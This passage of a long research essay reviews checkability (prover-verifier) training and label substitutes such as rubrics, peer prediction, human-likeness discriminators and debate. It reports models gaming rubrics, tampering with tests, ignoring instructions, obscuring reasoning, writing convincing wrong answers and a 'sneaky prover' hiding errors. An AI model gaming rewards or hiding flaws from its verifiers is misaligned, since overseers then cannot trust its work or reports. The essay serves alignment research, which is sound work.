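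The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12, and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

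These experiments measured opinions and donations, so they don't show how well people would detect errors if asked to check an argument. But they suggest that training a model for approval could reward it for adding claims faster than people can check them. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months, but that offers little protection in training, because people normally rate an answer soon after reading it.

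### When the labels are wrong

Labels may also be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some answers to their ChatGPT-generated problems may be incorrect. In a preliminary analysis, they found no significant difference between verifiers trained on the generated problems and those trained on the original ones.

Random mistakes in numerical labels may do limited harm. If someone records the age of Shawna's father as 812, hardly any solution will match it. The problem will drop out of the verifier's training because there will be no solution marked right to compare with the others. Chen and colleagues discard problems for which every solution appears wrong, which would remove most labels of this kind.

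A wrong label is more dangerous when it matches a common mistake. The model sometimes misreads the problem in a way that gives 75. If the recorded age is also 75, some solutions will probably match it, and training will then reinforce the misreading.

Wen and colleagues' programming reward is similar to a systematically wrong label, because it counts any program that passes two easy tests as correct. Every correct program passes, but so do many broken ones, with errors that people also tend to miss. Training on this reward made wrong programs more convincing, while training on the full set of tests made the model more accurate. A label that is usually right can therefore be a bad target if its mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

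Balancing a verifier's training set between solutions marked right and solutions marked wrong can make rare label errors common. Suppose a prover solves 98% of problems and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. About 2% of its solutions are wrong, and about another 2% are right but marked wrong. If solutions marked wrong make up half the training set, about half of them will actually be right, so about a quarter of the set will be mislabeled. Using only problems that have both solutions marked right and solutions marked wrong would remove most of these errors.

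The same mistakes distort measurement. A perfect verifier would accept correct solutions that are mislabeled as wrong, so its measured false acceptance rate in this example would be about 50%, even though its true rate is zero.

### Which uses most need a trusted label

Labels need to be most reliable when they are used to measure the results of training. A good test will reveal a poor verifier or a badly chosen reward, but unreliable test labels can make failed training look successful. The more accurate the prover is, the more carefully someone has to check the answers it appears to get wrong.

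Measurement needs far fewer labels than training. With about 900 wrong solutions, a researcher could estimate a false acceptance rate of around 10% to within two percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 problems.

Training the verifier has the next greatest need for accurate labels, because the verifier's mistakes carry over into the prover's reward. It can probably tolerate some random label errors, but not a pattern of errors that the prover can exploit. The prover's reward needs labels less if the verifier is robust, although iterative goodharting shows that imperfect verifiers eventually fail when provers are trained against them. Rough labels may be enough for balancing correct and incorrect examples if the developer checks the rarer kind.

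A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert judgements should therefore keep them for testing and never train on them.

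## Whether legibility carries over from labelled tasks to unlabelled ones

A few hundred expert judgements could test a model that writes research plans, but they would not be enough to train one. To get around this shortage, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training a model to write checkable solutions to many kinds of problem with known answers, in the hope that it will do the same for problems without known answers. They expect that this variety could make the approach work, but they trained only on grade-school mathematics and did not test the idea.

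Nobody else appears to have published a direct test, in which people would judge the open-ended work of a model trained for checkability on labelled tasks. The closest follow-up, Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, also uses problems with recorded answers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns accuracy or monitorability rather than legibility.

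The argument for the proposal has three premises:

- Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, even when there is no answer key.
- Writing checkable work is a general skill, so a model that practises on arithmetic also gets better at explaining a policy.
- The model keeps using the skill when no verifier rewards it.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared checking with solving on very hard mathematics. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, which took over 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. More than three-quarters of the solutions could not have been marked just by comparing a final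 answer with a recorded one.

Each model also graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it graded a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

This comparison is a weak test, because a model can match its score as a solver without checking anything. If it gets six steps out of ten right and then approves all ten, it has also judged six correctly. Catching one mistake without rejecting a correct step would make its checking score higher than its solving score.

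The results for weaker verifiers are more worrying. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted just over a fifth of the wrong steps, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 90% of them. Llama also accepted about 98% of the right steps, so its approval barely helped to distinguish right steps from wrong ones. Models that were worse at solving hard problems also tended to be worse at checking, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some ability to solve the problems itself. Verifiers newer than these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, probably catch more mistakes. But newer solvers are stronger too, and checkability training relies on a verifier much weaker than the solver.

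In other tasks, a model can check answers without being able to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On networks it had not seen, the model ranked real cycles above false ones about 99% of the time, even though it could not produce a single correct cycle itself.

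The difference probably arises because anyone can check a route by following it and looking for a missing link, while a reader checking an olympiad proof must also notice what the proof leaves out. Pandit and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted a general claim the solution had proved only at one point, and another argument that skipped a case it needed to cover. A research plan or policy analysis is more like the proof, since its worst fault may be an omission.

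### Flaws that nobody can find

A long argument can be harder to check than to write. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them is wrong, and a specialist needs an hour to check each step. A reviewer with 20 hours has a one in ten chance of reaching the bad step. They may strongly doubt the conclusion but be unable to find the error. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

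Even an honest author can make mistakes in a long argument. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 87% of 200-step arguments contain at least one error.

*Hard2Verify* contains a mild version of the problem. GPT-5's step-by-step marks were about 90% accurate at showing whether a solution contained any mistake, averaged over right and wrong solutions. When Pandit and colleagues used the same marks to find the first mistake, accuracy fell to 77%. Some decline is inevitable because finding the exact step is harder, but it means a reader can be told correctly that a solution contains a mistake and still be pointed to the wrong step.

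Known answers make this problem less serious during training. If a long solution ends in the wrong number, the label shows that it is wrong even if nobody can find the bad step, and the verifier can learn to score similar solutions lower. If a policy analysis has no recorded answer, a flawed argument looks the same as a sound one when nobody can find the flaw. A strict verifier could reject any argument too long to check, which would train the model to write shorter ones. But it would also reject true conclusions that have no short argument.

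### From easy problems to hard ones

If checkable writing is a general skill, it should extend to harder problems, other subjects and tasks with many acceptable answers. Kirchner and colleagues base their optimism partly on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and others, who trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models often became more accurate than the weaker ones. This is some reason to think that limited supervision can bring out abilities a model already has. But the study measured accuracy, not legibility, and its strong models had labels, though flawed ones, for the task they were learning.

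*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment. A model trained repeatedly on its own solutions to grade-school maths problems, using only those that had the right answer and passed automatic checks of the working. The checks rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers, mostly for arithmetic errors and inconsistent intermediate values. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. Accuracy levelled off at around 47% with checks on only the final answer, and fell to 41.4% with no checks.

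Checking the working on easy problems therefore seems to have helped with hard ones, although it beat checking answers by only about 20 problems out of 500, and some of that could be chance. The gains were larger in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks are less informative. The benefit was greatest on problems where a checker could look for similar things as in the training problems.

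Verifiers can do much worse on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to judge individual steps, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on the newer *Hard2Verify*. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are harder and the solutions come from stronger models, so the errors are probably subtler too.

### From one subject to another

Training against a program that checks formal proofs can carry over to a different checker. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes models that learned to write code that a program could prove correct. Neither the programming language Rust nor the checker used for it appeared in the training, yet the success rate for writing code on Rust tasks rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. Success rates were higher on tasks closer to the training data.

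Other attempts at transfer have been less successful. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on olympiad proofs did not transfer effectively to the mathematics of optimisation without further training in that field. *PhysProver* (2026) reports that training on formal physics proofs improved results on medium-level mathematics but worsened them on AIME competition problems.

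In all three projects, a program still checked the work in the new field. They therefore tested whether a model can satisfy a checker it wasn't trained with, which is easier than continuing to write checkable work when there is no checker.

There is also evidence that verifiers transfer better if they learn from varied examples. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes models trained to judge proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They improved on two benchmarks built by other researchers and on proofs rewritten in different styles. A competing verifier trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs did better on the test from the same source as its training data, but worse on average across the two benchmarks. These results support Kirchner and colleagues' expectation that diversity helps, but they cover only mathematics.

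The closest published test of whether clear reasoning itself carries over comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They first rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning, which left out steps a reader might need. They then tried to repair the damage by training on science questions from GPQA without using the answers. For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ reasoning traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ and its output $o_i$ is

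$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model would write output $o_i$ given the question and trace $z_k$. The reward is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the other traces, so a trace earns more if it contains the information that determines the output.

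An AI judge scored the reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' scales for readability and coverage. The training recovered 56% of the lost score on a test from the same collection of science questions, 42% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 24% on AIME problems. The benefit reached other subjects but was weaker there. The amounts are also small. The AIME score had fallen from 3.87 to 3.63, so recovering 24% of that loss added about 0.06 points.

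This measure doesn't account for whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose four traces address the problem about Shawna's father, and three lead to 45 while one leads to 75. If the probability given each trace is 0.9 for the answer it leads to and 0.02 for the other answer, the wrong trace gets a reward of 1.32 and the right ones get 0.28, because the wrong answer is rarer. Anwar and colleagues cap the highest rewards, which narrows the gap. A model could still score well on this objective without its errors becoming easier to catch.

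Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found uneven transfer when they trained two small models to answer correctly in mathematics, code and science, and to follow precise instructions. They mainly tested whether another model could detect from the reasoning when a hint planted in the question had influenced the answer. Training on science lowered one model's score slightly on science and considerably on code. Mixing all four kinds of data gave that model a peak score of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.54 without the instruction-following tasks.

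Scores on science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that they depend on a common skill or tendency. But better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvements mostly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the question, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. A model could improve in both respects without writing anything that helps a reader check its work.

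### From one correct answer to many acceptable ones

Disagreement between answers is also a less reliable sign of error in research plans than in mathematics. If two solutions to a grade-school maths problem give different answers, at least one is wrong, and a verifier trained on such problems can rely on this. But two plans for studying school breakfasts can recommend different designs and both be sound. A verifier that treated disagreement as a sign of error would reject good plans, and a model trained to satisfy it might learn to write only the most conventional plans.

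In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task directly. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded one copy for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another for answers to open-ended chat requests, scored by a model of human preferences. The last two columns give win rates on two tests in which a language model judges open-ended answers.

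| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat brought almost the full improvement in mathematics, even though the model never saw a correct answer. Training on mathematics brought about 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. The 71% is substantial for a model trained only on competition problems, though Yin and colleagues emphasise the shortfall. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning to give orderly responses at all, since the starting model had not been trained to do so.

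Training on more labelled subjects didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many fields, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. This is evidence against relying on variety alone, but it isn't decisive. The tests measure which answer a judge prefers, and the judge may not prefer the checkable one. Also, neither model was trained with a verifier that rewarded clear working.

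*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that training only on multiple-choice versions of open-ended requests substantially improved performance on open-ended tasks. These questions have a correct choice only because something has already ranked the candidate answers, so the approach changes the form of the labels but still needs a trustworthy source for them.

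### Whether the habit lasts without a verifier

Models carry behaviours learned in training, including bad ones, into tasks where nothing rewards them. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly about science, its reasoning about mathematics also became less complete. They cite Hadida and others (2026), who found that training that judged only a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks outside its training.

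A good habit may therefore persist too, but later training can weaken it. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised the average monitorability score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps. Over the next 500 steps, with nothing in the reward to keep it high, the score fell by 0.04 from its peak.

Developers usually also train models on general requests, with rewards based on people's preferences. If this stage came after checkability training and readers preferred short, confident answers, it would reward the model for leaving out the working that made its answers checkable. Developers could instead put checkability training last or mix the two. Nobody seems to have tested how legible answers remain under either arrangement, and Anwar and colleagues leave the effect of later training on their method to future work.

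### A tidy analysis with a false premise

The most serious objection to the proposal is that the model may carry over only the look of a clear solution. Suppose an education authority asks whether to extend free breakfasts to 40 more schools, and a model trained on mathematics writes this invented analysis:

1. The schools have 12,000 pupils and open 190 days a year, which makes 2,280,000 pupil-days.
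2. Breakfasts raised attendance by two percentage points in the pilot schools. The same effect here would add 45,600 days of attendance.
3. At 80p each, breakfasts for every pupil would cost £1,824,000 a year.
4. This is £40 per extra day of attendance, compared with £60 for the authority's current programme. The authority should extend the breakfasts.

The arithmetic is right, but the second line contains a false claim. Attendance rose by two points in the pilot schools, but it also rose by 1.5 points in the other schools during the same period. If breakfasts account for only the remaining half a point, they would add 11,400 days at £160 each, and the recommendation is wrong.

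A reviewer with ten minutes would probably check the multiplication, because the layout makes that easy, and then approve the analysis. They might do better with a clumsier draft that said, "Attendance in the pilot schools rose from 91% to 93%. I have no figures for the other schools." That draft is more checkable because it gives the reviewer a reason to ask for the missing figures.

Training on grade-school mathematics would do little to teach a model to write that sentence. A word problem normally supplies every fact the solution needs, so a small verifier can check a false premise against the text. The prover learns to show its calculations, but its solutions never have to include the source of a fact or note missing evidence.

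If reviewers treat orderly working as a sign of care, this training could make them accept more wrong analyses and feel more confident in doing so. Without labels, nobody would see the false acceptance rate rise. When Wen and colleagues trained models for human approval, they could detect such a rise only because their tasks had labels.

*UQ* (2025) shows that approval can be misleading when nobody knows the answer. It collected unsolved questions and used an automated validator to screen models' answers. Answers to 144 questions passed. Human reviewers checked the answers to 91 of these questions and found that most were wrong. They accepted at least four answers from one model, o3-pro.

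The validator may not have been especially poor. If only one answer in 100 is right, and a validator accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about five in six of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Reviewers of very difficult open-ended work would face the same problem, and it would get worse if wrong answers became modestly more convincing.

### How far adversarial training answers the objection

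Checkability training penalises mere tidiness, because the sneaky prover gives the verifier tidy solutions that are labelled as wrong. Once right and wrong solutions are equally tidy, the verifier can reduce its errors only by finding a difference in the working, so the helpful prover can no longer raise its score through layout alone. Kirchner and colleagues' later verifiers were harder to fool, including by attackers with different rewards, so this pressure seems to have worked on their problems.

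*Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives another example of an adversary that makes training harder to exploit. Its method rewards a model for passing a checker and for writing outputs that resemble human ones. The adversary is a second model, which is trained to tell the first model's outputs from human ones. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, this method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the checker alone taught the model to exploit the flaw.

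But resemblance to human writing is also a matter of appearance. It probably helped with the puzzle because people solving it would not normally write output that exploits the checker. Human analysts, however, often mistake a general rise in attendance for the effect of a programme, so the breakfast analysis could closely resemble their work and still be wrong.

A verifier may also depend on features of its training examples that the sneaky prover never changes. Razin and colleagues compared two nearly identical ways of turning a language model into a judge of responses. One relied more on exact wording and was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though it matched or beat the other on new subjects. In checkability training, the helpful and sneaky solutions come from the same model, so several rounds might not reveal that the verifier depends on the usual phrasing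 of a grade-school solution.

The main limit of the reply is that the verifier learns only from errors the sneaky prover can make on labelled tasks. To prepare for the breakfast analysis, it would need labelled examples of convincing arguments for false claims about the world. Some could come from studies that later failed to replicate, or from forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. A small verifier would still lack most of the relevant facts, just as Phi-3-Mini lacked the chemistry to judge hard science questions. But it might learn to give a low score to any claim about cause and effect that has no comparison to support it. The prover would then have to include results from the other schools, which a reviewer could look up.

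If training across many subjects carries the helpful prover's clear writing over to policy analysis, it may also carry over the sneaky prover's skill at hiding errors. Kirchner and colleagues' method uses one model for both roles, so a developer who extended it to many subjects would have good reason to train the sneaky prover as a separate model and never release it.

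## Substitutes for correct-answer labels in open-ended tasks

A developer training a model to write better research plans needs another source of reward because there is no recorded answer to compare each plan with. Researchers have tried lists of criteria, agreement between models, resemblance to human work, debate, and checkers that judge a whole proof. Most of these replace the labels used to reward the prover, and a few also replace the labels used to train the verifier. Researchers still relied on recorded answers, human experts or stronger models to test whether the training worked.

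### Turning a request into a checklist

A checklist replaces the broad question of whether a response is good with several narrow ones. For the breakfast study, the questions might be whether the plan compares schools that serve breakfast with schools that don't, explains how to measure attendance, and fits the budget. A rubric is much the same, but usually has a weight for each criterion.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers automatically wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. Small models first wrote responses of varying quality to each request. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways a response could fail and turned them into yes-or-no requirements, each with a weight from 0 to 100. To grade a new response, the larger model scored it 25 times on each requirement, from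 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If code could check a requirement exactly, such as the number of commas, a program also gave a score of 0 or 100, which the researchers averaged with the model's score.

Averaging the two scores is odd because a response can get points for a requirement it plainly failed. If the model gives 90 to a response with a missing comma and the program gives 0, the response still gets 45.

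The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better of two responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer responses like it. The model's score on InFoBench, which tests how many requirements a response satisfies, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When training instead used a single overall score for each response, without a checklist, the model scored 76.1. The same judge scored the responses in both cases, so this is good evidence that the checklist helped.

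The paper's title overstates its results. Training with two existing reward models gave scores of 82.0 and 83.5 on InFoBench, though both made the model slightly worse at following precise formatting instructions. One also did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general preference. Checklists were the most consistent method, and their advantage was clearest for requests with many explicit requirements.

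In early experiments, the model also sometimes gamed the checklists by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response directly address the request.

### Rubrics for research plans

Most of the requirements in a chatbot request are visible in the request itself, but a research plan also has to meet requirements that the person asking may not have thought of. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took these requirements from published papers. A language model read each paper, described the problem it addressed and wrote a rubric for judging plans to solve that problem. After filtering, each problem had ten criteria.

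A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. For each criterion in the rubric, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and using money and effort efficiently. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violations, and the plan's score was the share of criteria it satisfied. The model writing the plans never saw the rubric, so the grader could be useful without being more capable than the writer.

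In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric criteria. Extending the method to medical papers and recent preprints produced relative improvements of 12–22%, as judged by juries of leading language models.

This is the best result for any of these substitutes on a task with no answer key, because experts judged the plans. However, they only said which plan they thought was sounder, and nobody carried out the plans to see which worked.

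A rubric drawn from one paper can also treat that paper's approach as the only correct answer. One published example asks for a method of improving the instructions that language models read before using software tools. One criterion requires the method to decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the instructions. A plan that ended revisions once the models' mistakes with the tools stopped decreasing might be just as good, but it would fail that criterion.

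### How a model games a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains hard on rubric scores. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative for something the response should avoid, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier thinks the criterion applies and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

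Suppose a rubric for the breakfast study weights comparison schools at 5, an explanation of how to measure attendance at 3, and unsupported claims at −2. A plan with all three scores 0.8. The unsupported claim lowers the score by only 0.2, even if it would ruin the study.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three leading models judged the same answers by the same rubrics. At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria for which the verifier had just started giving credit and measured the share on which all three panel models disagreed with it. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

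The verifiers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something that wasn't in the answer, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. For example, a criterion might require a plan to name the comparison schools and explain how they were chosen, and a verifier might accept a plan that only named them. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, with the three kinds in similar proportions.

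A better verifier helps, but it can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In medicine, the panel preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger verifier on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding something or being verifiably correct. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong.

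The panel is also an imperfect reference, because its members may dislike long answers more than a patient would. In addition, the researchers trained only one model in each configuration. Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit after plans became much longer in early experiments, which may partly explain why their plans fared better. Their grader could also reject a criterion because of a flaw the rubric didn't mention.

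### Detecting and limiting the damage

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem with a simple equation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's score $J$ for a response is the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

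Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$. A developer sees only the score $J$, so a rise in $J$ could mean better responses, more exploitation of the judge's biases, or both.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) estimates the change in $B$ by grading the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. Only a widening gap between their scores counts as hacking, so a constant difference doesn't matter. But if both judges give higher scores for precise figures, including invented ones, training could add more invented figures and raise both scores without widening the gap.

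Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step to limit hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins. The two approaches could work together.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide, without a stronger judge, when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. A rising likelihood suggests that the model is learning to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, this likelihood had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric scores, and it peaked within 100 training steps of when they did.

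This measure partly replaces correct-answer labels for deciding when to end a round of training. But it tracks how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. It kept improving until the end of the medical run in which the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model to the trained one.

### Agreement between answers

A model can also answer the same question many times, and training can reward the answers that agree with the majority. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, so training on the majority can make the model more accurate. But on questions where the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Training on the majority then makes the wrong answer more common and the next majority even more likely to be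 wrong.

Suppose 10 out of 16 solutions misread the problem about Shawna's father and give his age as 75. Those ten earn the reward and the six that give 45 don't, because the reward goes to the most common answer, even when it is wrong.

Agreement is also hard to define for research plans, since two good plans may have little in common. Peer prediction gets around this by asking whether one answer helps to predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question and use a separate, possibly much weaker, model to score them. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is another model's answer, the score is

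$$\log p(A_t\mid A_s)-\log p(A_t)$$

where $p$ is the scoring model's estimate of how likely $A_t$ is, with or without having read $A_s$. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers less surprising. An uninformative answer scores about zero.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if all the models share beliefs about how their answers are related. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs if there are enough answering and scoring models with sufficiently varied beliefs.

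One test of peer prediction began by training Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Llama was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The scoring model had only 135 million parameters, less than 2% as many as Llama, yet the training restored most of the lost accuracy. Using a seven-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

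Peer prediction's use of such a weak scorer is impressive and makes the method attractive where no trusted model is as capable as the one in training. But the experiment tested whether the method could undo deliberate deception. When Qiu and colleagues applied it to an ordinary Llama model, it made little difference to accuracy. The deception experiment also had three honest answering models and only one instructed to deceive. The theorems cover one model deceiving alone, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

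Mistakes shared by honest models can also cause a correct answer to be penalized. Suppose most of the answering models honestly but wrongly answer that Shawna's father is 75, and the scoring model initially gives the answer 75 a probability of 0.3. Reading one model's answer of 75 might raise that probability to 0.8, for a score of +0.98. Reading the correct answer might lower it to 0.2, giving the one model that is right a score of −0.41. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an honest answer can still be wrong.

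Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An answer that explains the tempting misreading might therefore help to predict 75. A bare answer of 45 would not, and a small scoring model might not make the connection. In the breakfast analysis, every model in a group could wrongly attribute the rise in attendance to breakfasts because that mistake is common in their training text.

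Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, tested a related method on mathematics. Three small models answered in turn, each given the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests, without any recorded answers in training. However, the models trained on questions from the same tests, so it isn't clear how much they would improve on new questions.

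It is also unclear why the method works. Each model trains on its own response, and Feng and colleagues give more weight to responses that are less informative about the final answer. They say this corrects those responses more strongly. But the training rule, as printed, makes a model more likely to repeat its response, so a larger weight should reinforce a mistake more. The improvement may come mainly from the last model in each sequence, which trains on an answer it wrote after seeing the others' answers. The models take turns going last.

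### Resemblance to human work

People's own work offers another signal. The method in *Right in the Right Way*, called VARL, uses a second model, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a piece of work came from the human examples. The reward multiplies this probability by the result of a correctness check:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the finished program without the model's reasoning. Work that fails the correctness check gets a reward of 0, and work that passes gets a higher reward the more human it looks.

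The researchers first used VARL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. On 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the model changed about as much of each program as people did. Training only on correctness, as measured by running tests on each program, reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. With the discriminator alone, the edits were small but accuracy didn't improve, because the model needed the tests to learn which fixes worked.

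The second task was writing stories. A story has no correct answer, so the gate was another model's judgment of whether the story was better than one written by a person. With GPT-5.5, a different and stronger model, as the judge, the trained model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. That is a large improvement, though stories as good as the human ones should win about half the time.

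Training on the judge's assessments alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories became much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The discriminator, which favoured resemblance to human writing, discouraged this sameness because an unusually common feature helps it to recognise the model's work.

Multiplying the two signals instead of adding them matters most when the checker is easy to cheat. If a program passes by tampering with its own tests, and the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.02, adding the signals produces a high reward of 1.02, while multiplying them produces only 0.02. Multiplication worked much better in the number puzzle with a flawed checker, but the choice made little difference for bug fixing.

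The examples for that puzzle came from another language model, and 10% of them contained cheating. The method still reduced cheating to about 1%, so it can work even when some examples are bad.

It would have more trouble with a mistake that people often make. If $\rho$ is how often a feature appears in human work and $\pi$ is how often it appears in the model's, the best possible discriminator gives work with that feature a probability of

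$$D^*=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}$$

Suppose 40% of human analyses of school breakfasts leave out the comparison schools, but the model leaves them out only 10% of the time. A discriminator that uses only this feature gives a score of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to an analysis without comparison schools and 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 to one with them. Unless a separate check catches the mistake, the model gets twice as much reward for leaving them out as for including them.

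Human-like work isn't necessarily easy to check. People write many hard-to-follow proofs and persuasive bad arguments, and a model could learn to imitate those too. A small edit is probably easier to review than a rewritten program, but the researchers measured the size of the edits, not whether reviewers caught more bugs.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend different answers and try to persuade a weaker judge. Developers can train the debaters without recorded answers by rewarding them based only on the judge's decision. Khan and others made debaters more persuasive without recorded answers or training. They had the models write several arguments, kept the ones that a judge model preferred, and had the models revise arguments in response to criticism. Their main result is the title of their 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

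This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing. Choosing among a model's arguments may favor misleading ones less than training does. A debater also has an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes. If one model argues that breakfasts raised attendance by two points, the other can reply that attendance rose by 1.5 points in schools without them. The judge can then look up that figure instead of having to notice what the analysis left out.

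Debate therefore suits problems where a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. It is less useful for obfuscated arguments, because the opponent may not find the flaw either, and the judge may not understand the objection. It also does not protect against a false premise that both debaters accept. Debate did not help the verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's graph test, though that task was well suited to questioning a single prover.

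Two debaters arguing over research plans might be defending equally good designs. Each would still have an incentive to make the other's design look bad, and the judge might choose the better debater. Evidence that language models can already out-argue skilled people makes this a serious concern, although an opponent of similar ability should cancel out some of the advantage.

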